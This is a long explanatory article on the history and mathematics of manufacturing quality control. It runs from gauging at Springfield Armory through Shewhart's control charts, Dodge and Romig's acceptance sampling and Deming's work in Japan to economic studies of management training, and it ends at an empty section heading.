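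By the early 1920s engineers were writing whole books about such choices. Buckingham (1921), who worked for Pratt & Whitney, a maker of machine tools and gauges, covered design, tolerances, drawings, gauging and inspection as parts of one subject in *Principles of Interchangeable Manufacturing*. *The control of quality in manufacturing* (Radford, 1922) had a title that went beyond the fit of parts, and it treated the control of quality as a subject in its own right.

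### Rejected parts and working rifles

The limits built into the gauges at Springfield Armory were often wrong or missing. Until the First World War, inspectors kept many of the tolerances only in their heads. One officer who wrote about the Armory's gauges said that an inspector "literally carried the tolerances 'under his hat'". This worked well enough while experienced men made the rifles in one place, but outside firms could not work to tolerances that nobody had written down. In 1917 the Armory hired a gauge company, Greenfield Tap and Die, to work out the tolerances of the existing rifle from parts the Armory was already making, add them to the drawings and design gauges to match.

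Written tolerances had their own problems, because it was hard to know which dimensions mattered. During that war the chief inspector at Remington's Eddystone plant hung a rifle in his office made entirely of parts that had failed inspection. It shot very well on the test range, and he kept it as a lesson for inspectors who were too fussy. At Springfield, inspectors rejected a batch of bayonet blades for being more than 0.002 inches off the specified thickness. An officer with combat experience approved the batch, using the scabbard as a "go" gauge to check that the blades fit.

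In 1924 the Armory's gauge section took on the job of making final inspection gauges for the Army's M1911 pistol, which Colt produced in Hartford. The section spent nearly seven years designing them from the drawings held at Springfield. When inspectors tried the gauges on Colt's parts in 1932, they did not fit at all. Colt had been making working pistols that did not match the drawings. Rejecting them would have cost more than new gauges, so the Armory remade the gauges to fit the pistol.

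The Second World War produced a much larger example. Springfield put the M1, a semi-automatic (self-reloading) rifle, into production in 1936. In the summer of 1943 the Armory picked ten of its M1s at random, took them apart, mixed the parts and built ten rifles without filing or selecting any of them. All ten worked. When ten Winchester M1s went through the same test, two needed some minor stoning and bending.

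Lieutenant Colonel Gallagher, who led a reform of inspection at the Armory in 1944, reported that some critical components from its Hill Shops averaged more than 50% defective when measured against the drawings. Yet 98% passed the final functioning test. Inspectors had regularly used only about thirty of the 550 final inspection gauges for the M1. The main test of a part was whether it went into a rifle easily.

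The tolerances on the drawings were tighter than the machines could hold, and even the gauge makers struggled to make gauges that accurate. Inspectors and production managers asked for many changes to the drawings. When a change was too difficult or too slow, and the Army needed the rifles, the inspectors had little choice but to pass borderline parts that would work.

Most of those parts did not match the drawings but were fit for use, like a lock with a faceplate slightly thinner than the drawing allows. The drawings were probably stricter than necessary for the rifle to work. Gallagher thought it fortunate that the M1 performed well when its parts were not made to gauge, and he was right, since nobody had planned it. In 1953 the Armory formalized the practice of accepting small departures with a list of allowed deviations from the M1 drawings that inspectors could apply to contractors'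 rifles.

But the 98% does not prove that gauging was a waste of time. A functioning test shows that a rifle works when it leaves the factory, and a part can pass it and still wear out early. Spare parts also have to fit rifles that nobody at the factory will see, which is presumably why only they still had 100% gauging in early 1944. If half the parts fail a gauge and inspectors pass them anyway, the gauge no longer works as a warning. A harmless part that is slightly out of tolerance fails just as a dangerous one that is badly out does, and only an experienced person can tell them apart. By 1944 the Armory was short of such people, because many had gone into the forces, and nearly constant use was wearing out its machines and gauges.

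A low rejection rate did not prove good quality either. The Armory was rejecting very few barrels for its .50-calibre machine guns, while the Frigidaire Company rejected about 13%. This embarrassed Armory officials, because the difference came from the inspection, not the barrels. The small number of fines at Wildberg is hard to interpret for the same reason.

More sensitive inspection can also reject parts that would have worked. Early in the war the Armory began testing finished barrels by magnetising them in an oil bath with metal filings, which gather along small cracks. The test found so many flaws that people questioned the rejections, since the flaws were often too slight to cause problems when the barrel was fired. In 1943 engineers switched to a dry version that worked on rough barrels, so they could test barrels before anyone spent time machining them.

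Gauges that checked size could not detect some faults. In 1891 the Armory received castings for firing pins in the wrong alloy. The pins would have been too soft and deformed in use, no matter how precisely workers machined them. Gauges could not detect design faults either. The first version of the 1903 rifle had a cleaning rod that doubled as a bayonet, and troops already had the rifle when President Theodore Roosevelt called the rod "about as poor an invention as I ever saw". The Ordnance Department stopped production and altered the existing rifles to take a knife bayonet. The M1 rifle could seize if rain washed the lubricant off one part of the bolt, however closely the rifle matched the drawings. Its designer, John Garand, suggested adding a small roller to fix this in 1943, and the Army's next rifle, the M14, had one.

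### Splitting the inspector's job in two

Gallagher's 1944 reforms separated two tasks that the Armory had treated as one. A new Manufacturing Inspection Division, outside the Inspection Department's control, checked parts during production to help workers make them well, which requires someone close to the machine. A Final Inspection Division decided whether the Army should accept the finished parts, which requires someone with no stake in the output. At least in principle, this division acted for the Ordnance Department, as government inspectors did at private contractors' plants.

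Many inspectors moved to the manufacturing side and returned to the shop floor. They began checking parts at the machine, first the M1's bolt and gradually others, instead of waiting until a tray of parts had been through several operations. They also watched for wear in the machines, the cutting tools and the fixtures that held the work. Machine operators gauged their own parts as they went. By 1945 graphs at individual machines recorded quality every half hour, so an operator could see a problem developing and sharpen a tool before parts went out of tolerance. These changes partly reversed the arrangement of 1906–08, when the Armory had kept inspectors away from the workers to protect the inspectors' independence. Final inspectors still had that protection, but workers now got advice in time to use it.

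The gauges needed inspecting too. During the war the Armory used about 25,000 of them daily, and a laboratory of forty men and women checked them, along with incoming tools. In the early 1950s, when inspectors rejected large numbers of a particular part, the Armory examined the gauges as carefully as the machines that had made the part. Sometimes the gauge used during production and the gauge used at the end gave different results.

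Final inspectors stopped trying to check everything. Gallagher's office used the mathematics of sampling to set how many pieces they examined in each inspection, a number inspectors had previously chosen themselves. They still checked every piece of a part only if its failure could directly injure the soldier holding the rifle.

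## How does statistical quality control work?

Engineers in the American telephone business developed much of the sampling mathematics that the Springfield Armory adopted in 1944. They had started twenty years earlier at Western Electric, which made equipment for AT&T. Western Electric produced parts by the million, and inspecting every one was expensive and often caught faults too late.

Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked there and later at AT&T's research laboratories, described the problem in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). A telephone had 201 parts, and the lines and equipment that connected one telephone to another had about 110,000 more. If each part in a telephone had one chance in a thousand of being bad, the chance that all were good would be 0.999^201, or about 82%, so nearly one telephone in five would contain a bad part. Testing every finished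 telephone can keep the bad ones from customers, but by then the factory has already paid to assemble them. Shewhart pictured production as a funnel, with checks along the way to throw out bad material early and a full inspection at the narrow end. But every extra check cost money, and some tests destroy the goods, such as blowing a fuse to find out what current it takes.

In 1924, Shewhart had the job of interpreting inspection records from Western Electric's Hawthorne Works. He saw that the company's many records were little help in predicting the quality of future goods, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, a chapter of an online textbook. On 16 May that year, he issued a memorandum containing a sketch of a control chart, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* from NIST, the US government's measurement institute. A control chart plots sample results over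 time, with limits that separate ordinary variation from signs of a particular cause.

### Chance causes and assignable causes

Shewhart asked his readers to write the letter *a* again and again, trying to make every one the same. Nobody can, because the paper is rough in places, the pencil lead is uneven, and there are other causes the writer could not name. Yet one person's letters vary within a certain range and remain recognisably different from somebody else's. Shewhart thought manufactured goods varied in the same way. He called quality "controlled" when past experience lets someone predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

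Only some kinds of chance allow such predictions. Few people would bet much on the price of a particular share thirty years from now, but most would bet that a penny tossed a hundred times on that day will come up heads about fifty times. Shewhart called any unknown cause of variation a "chance cause". When the same set of chance causes keeps operating, as it does with the penny, the results settle into a stable pattern. He called a cause outside that stable set, such as a blunt cutting tool or a bad delivery of steel, an "assignable cause", and assumed that a manufacturer could find and remove it. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who did much to spread Shewhart's ideas, later renamed the two "common" and "special" causes.

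*Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, another chapter of the same textbook, has an example from an eleven-year-old's science project. Patrick Nolan recorded when his school bus arrived each morning for about five weeks. It usually came between 8:15 and 8:22, depending on traffic, weather and how quickly other children got on. On two mornings it came at about 8:28. Patrick noted that the door opener had broken on one of those mornings and that the bus had a new driver on the other.

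When there is an assignable cause, someone should look for it and may be able to fix it the same day. When chance causes make a result a little worse than usual, there is nothing special about that day to find. Reducing this variation requires changing the process itself, perhaps by buying a better machine or choosing another material, which usually takes money and a manager's approval.

### A chart for sticking locks

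A lock factory might test 200 finished locks every working day and count a lock as defective if its key sticks. If the testers find 100 defective locks among 5,000 over 25 days, the average is 2%, or about four a day. Some days they will find two and others seven, even if nothing in the factory changes, so the factory's managers need to know how many are too many to blame on chance.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically spread around their average. If each defective lock is scored as 1 and each good lock as 0, the scores average 0.02. Their variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. If the locks are independent of each other, the variance of the daily defect rate is 0.0196 divided by 200, or 0.000098. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.0099, or 0.99 percentage points.

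Shewhart set the limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Here the upper limit is 2% plus 2.97 percentage points, or 4.97%. The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart has none. Since 4.97% of 200 locks is 9.94, nine defective locks in a day are within the limit and ten are outside it. A clerk draws lines across the chart at 2% and 4.97%, and adds a dot every evening for that day's defect rate. When a dot lands above the upper line, someone looks for an assignable cause.

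The size of the sample matters as much as the percentage. Shewhart compared a year of monthly results for two kinds of telephone apparatus. For both, the worst months were 3.0% and 2.8% defective. Inspectors had examined about 480 pieces a month of the first kind, which put the upper limit at 2.5%, so both months were above it. Engineers later found at least some of the causes. Inspectors had examined only about 150 pieces a month of the second kind, which put the limit at about 3.3%. Its 3.0% came from three defective pieces out of 99, which chance alone could easily produce.

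Setting up a chart usually takes several rounds, because something may have been wrong with the process when the early data were collected. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* recommends starting with at least 25 samples. In its example, a factory measured the resistance of electrical coils in samples of five, and four of the 25 samples fell outside the limits. One was taken on the day the factory first used a new supplier's materials, one when the oven was too hot, and one when a worker had used the wrong die. Nobody could find a reason for the fourth. The factory can remove a sample if it has found the cause and can prevent it from recurring, then recalculate the limits from the remaining samples. Leaving the bad samples in would make the limits too wide and hide later problems.

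### False alarms and missed changes

Someone reading a control chart can mistake ordinary variation for trouble or miss a real change because it looks like ordinary variation.

The first mistake can make the product worse, even though it looks like extra care. Suppose a machine cuts lock pins to an average of exactly 5.00 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The operator measures each pin and corrects the machine by the full error, so if a pin is 0.03 too long, he sets the machine 0.03 shorter. But that error was due to chance and would not have carried over to the next pin, which now has its own chance error plus an unnecessary correction of 0.03. Since the two are independent and equally variable, the variance doubles and the standard deviation rises by about 41%, to 0.028. If the drawing allows 0.05 either way and the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about 1.2% of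 pins would be outside the tolerance if he left the machine alone, compared with about 7.7% with his corrections.

Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of real changes, so Shewhart weighed the cost of looking for trouble that is not there against the cost of overlooking trouble that is. He didn't think mathematics alone could determine the right limits. Chebyshev's theorem guarantees only that at least eight ninths of results lie within three standard deviations of the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Shewhart chose three standard deviations because in his experience it was "an acceptable economic value".

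If the results follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), false alarms are much rarer than Chebyshev's theorem allows. Roughly 1.5 results in a thousand fall beyond each limit, according to Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts*. The more exact figure is 1.35 per thousand, or 2.7 for both limits together, which is one false alarm in about 370 samples.

The lock chart has more false alarms than this. The exact chance comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of defective locks in a sample. If the defect rate holds steady at 2%, the chance of finding ten or more defective locks in a sample of 200 is about 0.75%, or one sample in 134. That is about two false alarms a year for a factory that tests one sample every working day. The lock chart has no lower limit, so the fairest comparison is with the normal figure for the upper limit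 alone, one in 741. The lock chart's rate is higher because a count that averages four cannot fall below zero but can rise well above eight, which gives its distribution a longer tail on the high side than the bell curve has.

Missing a real change is much more likely. If the true rate of sticking locks doubles to 4%, the chance that the next day's sample contains ten or more is only about 28%, and a signal would take between three and four days on average. If the rate triples to 6%, the chance is about 77%. If the factory lowered the limit to two standard deviations, eight sticking locks would be enough to trigger a signal. The factory would then have a 55% chance of catching the doubled rate on the first day, but it would have a false alarm about once every 20 days.

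Many factories look for patterns as well as single points. Under one rule that grew out of Western Electric's practice in the 1930s, seven points in a row on the same side of the centre line are a signal, even if all are inside the limits. If each point is equally likely to be above or below the line, any given seven consecutive points will all fall on the same side by chance one time in 64. Each additional rule makes the chart more sensitive but also adds false alarms. A rule based on seven points in a row rising or falling has a particularly poor record of sending people to look for causes that don't exist.

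Shewhart thought that the real test of his limits was whether people found causes when a point fell outside them and failed to find any when the points stayed inside. His best example came from a project to find a cheaper insulating material. Engineers took 204 measurements of electrical resistance and plotted the average of each group of four. Several averages fell outside the limits, so the engineers looked for causes, found several and removed them. In the next series, every point was inside. Because the project was important, they went on looking for causes and found none.

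Shewhart picked this single example himself, so it cannot show how often the limits work. He also reported that the share of defective parts, across about thirty types of telephone part, fell from 1.4% to 0.8% by 1926 as engineers removed the causes. He acknowledged that this evidence was one-sided. It showed that people could find causes when points were outside the limits, but it did not show that there were no causes to find when points were inside.

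### In control but outside the specification

A factory can have a perfect control chart and still make bad goods. If 2% of its locks stick every day, the process is in control because the next day's result can be predicted within limits. The locks will keep sticking at that rate until someone changes the design, the machines or the materials. Shewhart regarded the state of control as roughly the best a manufacturer could economically achieve without such a major change.

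The pin machine with a standard deviation of 0.02 millimetres has the same problem. It is stable when left alone, but 1.2% of its pins are outside the tolerance. In its handbook, Western Electric treated sorting as a necessary part of production when a process could not make acceptable goods even if workers ran it properly. If the process could make acceptable goods, the need to sort them meant that somebody was not doing the job properly. Some of Springfield's trouble with the M1 rifle came from processes that could not make acceptable goods, and more careful workers could not have solved it.

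A process can also be out of control while every part meets the specification. Suppose a better machine cuts pins with a standard deviation of 0.005, and wear moves the average from 5.00 to 5.02. Practically every pin is still well within the specification's limit of 5.05. But if the chart shows the averages of four pins at a time, its limits are 0.0075 either side of 5.00, so the next average will very probably fall outside them. The operator can then deal with the wear before the machine makes any bad pins.

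Control limits are based on how the process behaves, while specification limits are based on what a designer thinks the product needs. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* warns against drawing specification limits on the chart because they are misleading. One reason is that averages vary less than single parts. Four pins measuring 4.93, 4.94, 5.06 and 5.07 average exactly 5.00, so their average would be plotted on the centre line even though none of the four is within tolerance. Factories therefore usually keep a second chart for the spread within each sample.

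### Judging a batch of locks by fifty

A control chart helps a manufacturer who can watch the process, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a crate of 1,000 locks may have no access to the factory. The buyer can instead use acceptance sampling, which means accepting or rejecting a whole batch based on a sample. Harold Dodge, who joined Western Electric shortly after Shewhart, wondered how many pieces an inspector needed to examine. He and his colleague Harry Romig published their answer in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), which aimed to protect the buyer with as little inspection as possible.

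In the simplest kind of plan, an inspector takes 50 locks at random and accepts the batch if no more than one is defective. If 5% of the locks in a large batch are defective, the chance that all 50 are good is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. The chance that exactly one is defective is 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹, or 20.2%, where the factor of 50 is needed because any of the 50 locks could be the defective one. The chance of accepting the batch is the sum of the two, about 28%. It is about 91% for a batch with 1% defective and about 3% for one with 10%.

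These percentages are points on the plan's operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of accepting a batch against the true percentage of defective locks in it. The curve starts at 100% for a batch with no defects and falls gently at first, to 91% at a defect rate of 1%. It then drops more steeply, to 74% at a rate of 2% and 50% at about 3.3%. After that it levels off, reaching 28% at a rate of 5% and 3% at 10%.

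An ideal curve would drop vertically, with every good batch accepted and every bad one refused. Only a faultless inspection of every piece could produce it. Larger samples make the curve steeper, but they quickly become expensive. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, from the same online textbook, works out plans for a batch of 500 pieces. Each plan has about a 95% chance of accepting a batch with 5% defective and about a 20% chance of accepting a batch that is unacceptably bad. The inspector needs a sample of 51 if "unacceptably bad" means 15% defective, but 226, nearly half the batch, if it means 8%.

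The size of a sample matters much more than its share of the batch. Fifty locks picked at random are nearly as good a guide to a batch of 100,000 as to a batch of 1,000. A rule such as "inspect a tenth of every batch" therefore gives weak protection on small batches and wastes work on very large ones.

### What buyer and maker can agree on

The acceptable quality level is the highest defect rate that the buyer and maker agree is satisfactory, and a plan normally accepts about 95% of batches at that rate. The lot tolerance (a lot is a batch) is a defect rate so high that the plan should rarely accept a batch with it, usually no more than 10% of the time. The 50-lock plan accepts 95% of batches with a defect rate of about 0.7% and 10% of batches with a rate of about 7.6%. Between these two rates, whether a batch passes depends heavily on luck.

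The maker bears the risk that a good batch will fail inspection, and the buyer bears the risk that a bad one will pass. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, called these the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. They fixed the consumer's risk at 10% and looked for the plan that met it with the least inspection. Their example used batches of 1,000 pieces, a lot tolerance of 3% defective, and a maker whose usual defect rate was 0.45%. If a batch failed, inspectors checked every remaining piece.

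An inspector could take 75 pieces and allow no defects, but then 29% of the maker's ordinary batches would fail. Including the full inspections of failed batches, the inspector would examine an average of 340 pieces per batch. Taking 325 pieces and allowing six defects would hardly ever fail an ordinary batch, but the inspector would have to examine 325 pieces every time. The plan that required the least inspection was to take 170 pieces and allow two defects, which meant examining an average of 205 pieces per batch.

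The average outgoing quality limit applies to goods after inspection. It assumes that inspectors check every item in a failed batch and replace the defective ones. The average defect rate that reaches the buyer is then the incoming defect rate times the chance that a batch passes times the share of the batch outside the sample. For the 50-lock plan with batches of 1,000, this gives the following results.

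| Defect rate before inspection | Batches accepted on the sample | Defect rate after inspection | Average locks inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.9% | 135 |
| 3.2% | 52% | 1.6% | 504 |
| 5% | 28% | 1.3% | 735 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% | 968 |

The defect rate after inspection never exceeds about 1.6%, the plan's average outgoing quality limit. The buyer gets better locks when the incoming rate is 10% than when it is 1%, because at 10% inspectors sort nearly every batch by hand. The improvement comes entirely from that sorting, so anyone who adopts the plan but skips the full inspections loses the guarantee.

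The last column also shows why a maker would want to improve, since inspectors must check about seven times as many locks at 10% defective as at 1%. Dodge and Romig called the extra cost an argument, "in a language well understood by all", for removing the cause of the trouble. They found that this pressure usually kept the long-term rate below half the limit.

Many buyers prefer double sampling, which gives a doubtful batch a second chance. Under one such plan, an inspector takes 88 pieces, accepts the batch if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, he takes another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain no more than four defective pieces. This protects the buyer about as well as a single sample of 134, but when 1% of the pieces in a batch are defective, the inspector examines only about 106 on average. Double sampling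 is a poor choice when each test takes days, as tests for bacteria in food can. Dodge and Romig observed that people also liked it for psychological reasons, especially when a batch had narrowly failed.

In 1942 the two men completed a set of sampling tables for Army Ordnance. The tables used the acceptable quality level and assumed that a supplier would keep sending batches. If the supplier's quality fell below the agreed level, inspectors switched to a stricter plan, and the supplier bore the cost of more returned batches. Plans based on the lot tolerance and the outgoing limit also remain in use, in a standard from the standards organisation ASTM (2023).

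### What has to be true for the numbers to hold

The calculations begin with a count of defects, so the factory must agree on what a defect is and be able to measure or judge it. That is easy for a pin that must fit a gauge. For the finish on a faceplate, Dodge and Romig suggested comparing each piece with a standard sample. If a new inspector is stricter about scratches than the last one, the chart will show a problem even though the locks have not changed. No sampling formula could have corrected for the difference between how Springfield and Frigidaire inspected barrels.

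Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. If inspectors miss one defective lock in five, a batch with 5% defective locks will look like one with 4%, and the chance that the 50-lock plan accepts it rises from 28% to 40%.

When engineers cannot measure a quality directly, or can do so only by destroying the product, they can measure something related to it. Shewhart's example was the strength of a metal, which they could estimate from its hardness or its density. Using both gave a smaller error than using either alone. But the estimate is only as good as the known relationship between these measurements and strength, which engineers have to establish by breaking some pieces of metal. Dodge and Romig's tables do not suit destructive tests because they require inspectors to test every item in a failed batch, which would destroy the whole batch.

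The sample must also represent the batch. Dodge and Romig had in mind something like drawing numbered chips from a well-mixed bowl. Suppose a crate holds 1,000 locks, and the bottom layer of 100 came from a faulty machine. Half of that layer is defective and the other locks are sound, so 5% of the crate is defective. If the inspector checks a random sample of 50, he will refuse the crate about 72% of the time. If he takes his 50 from the top because it is easier, he will find no defects and accept the crate every time.

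The main danger in making a control chart is mixing goods made under different conditions. Shewhart grouped the insulation measurements in fours, in the order the engineers took them, so that each group was likely to come from a single set of conditions. The standard deviation estimated from within the groups was about 328 megohms. For all 204 measurements together it was about 465, because that figure included the changes he wanted to detect, and limits based on it would have been about 40% wider. Shewhart admitted that there was nothing sacred about the number four. Dodge recalled, in an account published by ASQ, the American Society for Quality, that he proposed samples of five for the shop floor because dividing by five is easier.

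A control chart needs a stable period from which to calculate its limits, and enough similar goods to fill at least 25 samples. Acceptance sampling protects the buyer whether or not the process is stable, and it is most useful when some batches are much worse than others. If the process is stable at 2% defective, the 50-lock plan will still refuse about 26% of batches by chance. The uninspected locks in those batches are on average no worse than the locks in the batches that passed, so a buyer who sends the failed batches back and receives others from the same process gains nothing.

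The simple sampling plans count every defect equally, so Dodge and Romig told users to group only defects of similar seriousness. For example, a scratched faceplate should not be counted together with a lock that traps someone inside a burning building. They also accepted that, when every piece could be inspected, sampling was unsuitable for faults so serious that none should get through.

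## Did statistical quality control improve quality?

The mathematics of control charts and sampling shows what these methods can do when their assumptions hold, but not how much better goods became in the factories that used them. Shewhart's figures for telephone parts were one-sided, as he admitted, and much of the later praise came from people who taught the methods for a living. Economists have carefully compared trained and untrained firms, but mostly to study management in general.

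### Slow adoption, then a war

Bell System engineers promoted their methods through American engineering and standards societies during the 1930s, and Shewhart went to London to meet British statisticians. Yet by 1937 only a dozen or so American mass-production industries used the methods routinely, according to *Introduction Historical Background*. Most engineers thought their own work was too unusual for the methods, and few industrial statisticians knew the new techniques. British industry adopted them faster, for products including coal, textiles, spectacle glass and building materials. Control charts do need a long run of similar goods, but the range of British uses suggests that fewer products were exceptions than the American engineers supposed.

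During the Second World War, the armed forces came to insist on statistical quality control from American manufacturers. They at first inspected virtually every unit they bought, and struggled to find and keep enough competent inspectors, according to ASQ's *The History of Quality*. They then turned to sampling tables and wrote them into contracts, so suppliers knew how the military would judge a batch.

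In December 1940 the War Department asked the American Standards Association for standards on statistical quality control. Dodge chaired the committee that wrote them, and its members included an Army ordnance expert, a man from a carpet company and Deming, according to Hunter's *Application of Statistical Methods in 1940*. The committee finished two of the three American War Standards by May 1941 and the third in 1942. The standards explained how to draw and use control charts and became the textbooks for a large training effort.

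Stanford University gave an intensive course in 1942 to people from war industries and military purchasing agencies. The War Production Board then set up a national programme that explained the methods to executives, trained quality staff at local colleges and sent advisers to factories with particular problems. People who took the courses then taught their colleagues. Neighbouring factories also formed groups to exchange experience, and in 1946 seventeen of these merged into the American Society for Quality Control, now ASQ.

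### Did the methods help to win the war?

*Introduction Historical Background* calls statistical quality control instrumental in the quality and cost-effectiveness of war goods, and cites the rise in American output of military aircraft from 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943. But a count of aircraft does not show how many were faulty, and the country was also building new factories and hiring millions of workers. Much of the increase also probably happened before most suppliers had trained anyone, since the first Stanford course took place in 1942 and the national programme came after it. Even the Springfield Armory did not take up the mathematics of sampling until 1944.

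Sampling must have saved inspectors a great deal of time, but it is harder to tell whether the goods improved. That would require comparing defect rates at similar factories with and without the methods, and production totals are not enough.

A much better estimate exists for another wartime course, Training Within Industry. This government programme gave war contractors free training between 1940 and 1945. Its three modules taught supervisors to train new workers, handle working relations and improve how jobs were done. An instructor taught groups of up to ten people in five two-hour meetings. The modules did not cover control charts or sampling.

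Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, followed all 11,575 firms that applied. Instructors were scarce, and each could teach only one module in one small district, so 6,056 firms got some training and the rest got none. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. Compared with the untrained firms, sales at the trained firms had risen by 5.3% within a year of the training and by 16% after ten years. The gain in productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials, grew from 6% to 27%. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in a comment with the same title, reproduced the main findings and got similar results with other samples and estimation methods.

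Those measurements cover sales and productivity, while the figures on defects come from the firms themselves. An electrical manufacturer, for example, recorded a 50% drop in defective products within a month of the module on instructing workers. That may well be true, but new workers also make fewer mistakes as they gain experience, and a programme's publicity seldom features firms without good results. The study also cannot show what the statistical courses achieved, because they were open to the same kinds of firms in the same years, and some firms in the untrained group may have been learning to use control charts.

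### Why American firms stopped

When the war ended, customers at home and abroad wanted more American goods than factories could make. Companies could sell everything they produced, so managers saw little point in extra effort on quality. Many of the women who had worked in inspection and quality improvement left, and the returning soldiers who replaced them did not know the methods. Most programmes ended with the government contracts, according to ASQ.

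Deming thought the training had been too superficial to have a lasting effect. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), he complained that quality programmes too often ended with sending a man on an eight-day course in elementary statistics, when they should have started there. Sampling survived where a powerful customer still demanded it, and the armed forces kept issuing new versions of their sampling tables for decades.

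Firms may have given up the methods because they had gained little from them, or because managers had never noticed the gains. As long as buyers took whatever they could get, a company lost little by misjudging whether the methods helped.

### Deming and Japan's recovery

Deming first went to Japan soon after the war to help with agricultural and other surveys. In 1950 the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers (JUSE) brought him in to teach quality control. Over the next two years he gave eight-day courses to about 1,100 engineers. He also lectured to the heads of large companies, because he believed engineers could achieve little unless top managers took responsibility for quality.

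Deming (1969) wrote in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* that statistical quality control, as he defined it, "put Japanese industry into orbit" once translated into action. He reported that a steel company cut the coal it used per ton of steel by 28%, and that a pharmaceutical company got three times as much finished product from the same raw material. But he chose these examples himself and gave no figures for similar companies that did not use the methods. His definition also included market research, product redesign, stock levels and machine maintenance, so almost any sensible decision that used numbers would count in favour of the methods.

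Deming was far from the only person to teach quality control in Japan. He acknowledged that statistical quality control was already known there, in a country which had some of the world's finest statisticians. According to a chronology published by JUSE, American occupation staff taught quality control at a plant of the electrical company NEC in 1946. Statistics Views' *The unspoken hero in statistical quality control* credits Homer Sarasohn, an American engineer, with being the first to teach company management in post-war Japan. Training Within Industry also reached the country after the war. *Homer Sarasohn and American Involvement in the Evolution of Quality Management* (Fisher, 2009) found "profound lack of agreement" about what was done and who deserves recognition for it.

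The timing makes it even harder to isolate the effect of Deming or of any one method. Leitner points out that Deming was teaching on the eve of the revolution in electronics, an industry in which Japan went on to do very well. Japanese manufacturers also had skilled, cheap labour and growing export markets. The statistics may well have helped, since Japanese goods went from being known as junk to being known for their reliability, and the companies that managed this took the methods seriously. But this evidence falls far short of showing that statistics made Japan rich.

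Unlike the Americans, the Japanese kept going. JUSE ran courses almost every week and published a monthly journal. It also used the proceeds from Deming's lectures to fund a prize, for which companies prepared years in advance. From 1962 it promoted quality circles, small groups of foremen and workers who learned simple methods of analysis and applied them to their own jobs.

American firms returned to quality control when they started losing customers. The price of oil rose from $3 to $12 a barrel in 1973, and drivers who switched to small Japanese cars to save fuel found that they also broke down less. In 1980 NBC broadcast a documentary called *If Japan Can, Why Can't We?*, which introduced Deming to the American public. Ford lost $3 billion between 1979 and 1982, applied Deming's approach to a new model, the Taurus, and by 1986 was the most profitable American car maker, according to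 *Development of Quality as a Competitive Advantage*. Ford's recovery is often cited as evidence for Deming's approach, but the American economy also recovered in those years, and the Taurus was a new design that people liked. Ford later let its quality programmes slip.

### Trials in Italy and India

Economists have had two good opportunities to compare firms that received management help with similar firms that did not. The first came from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. The United States invited Italian managers on study trips to American factories but cut the budget in 1952, after firms had applied, so only firms in five provinces could take part. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2016) compares those firms with applicants from other provinces.

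The productivity of firms that sent managers rose by 15% within a year and by 49.3% over 15 years, relative to the firms left out, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*. After 15 years, 90% of the firms that sent managers were still in business, compared with 68% of those left out. Firms that received new American machines without management training also gained, but their advantage stopped growing after ten years. However, the programme covered factory operations, production planning, staff training and marketing, and Giorcelli notes that it lacked the quality management that a modern course would include. The study is therefore strong evidence that management matters, but it provides almost none about statistical quality control.

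The second study comes closer. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. Fourteen plants got five months of free consulting. Six control plants got only the first month, in which the consultants examined the plant and recommended changes. In the other four months, the consultants helped the 14 treatment plants adopt up to 38 standard practices, including regular maintenance, labelled stores and bonuses for good work.

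Several of the practices concerned quality. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects, but only 29% looked at the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way to act on them. A faulty loom could spoil cloth for weeks because the people who mended the cloth had no way to get the loom repaired. With daily records and meetings, managers could deal with the fault the next day.

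The share of the 38 practices in use rose from 26% to 63% in the treatment plants, and by only 12 percentage points in the control plants. After the help began, the treatment plants' score on an index that weights defects by seriousness was on average 32% lower than it would otherwise have been. A second estimate, based on how many of the practices plants adopted, is that defects fell about 2% for every extra percentage point. This implies a fall of about 54% for the treatment plants, whose adoption rose by 38 points on average, assuming that the consultants affected defects only through the practices. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* gives the published figures as roughly 50% fewer defects and 16.6% higher productivity within the first year.

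The trial has weaknesses. The researchers approached 66 firms, and the 17 that accepted may have been unusually willing to change. The consultants also measured the results of their own advice, although the researchers checked every other month and much of the data came straight from machine logs. People sometimes work better simply because someone is studying them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at the Western Electric works whose inspection records Shewhart studied. But the control plants also had consultants on site, and the treatment plants' improvement lasted for months after the intensive help ended.

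This is the best evidence that collecting defect data and acting on it reduces defects. But it tested a whole package of changes, so better maintenance and tidier stores could also have improved the cloth. The consultants' quality practices were daily records and meetings, with no mention of control limits or sampling plans. They looked for the causes of recorded defects, as Shewhart did, but did not use his statistics.

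Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) returned to the plants in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?*. The treatment plants' use of the practices had fallen from 60% to 46%, but was still well above the control plants', which had fallen from 40% to 32%. The researchers estimated that output per worker was 35% higher in the treated firms. Plants tended to drop practices when the plant manager changed, when the directors were busy, or when few other firms used the practice. American factories lost their trained people all at once in 1945, which helps to explain how a national programme could fade so quickly.

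### Finding faults and preventing them

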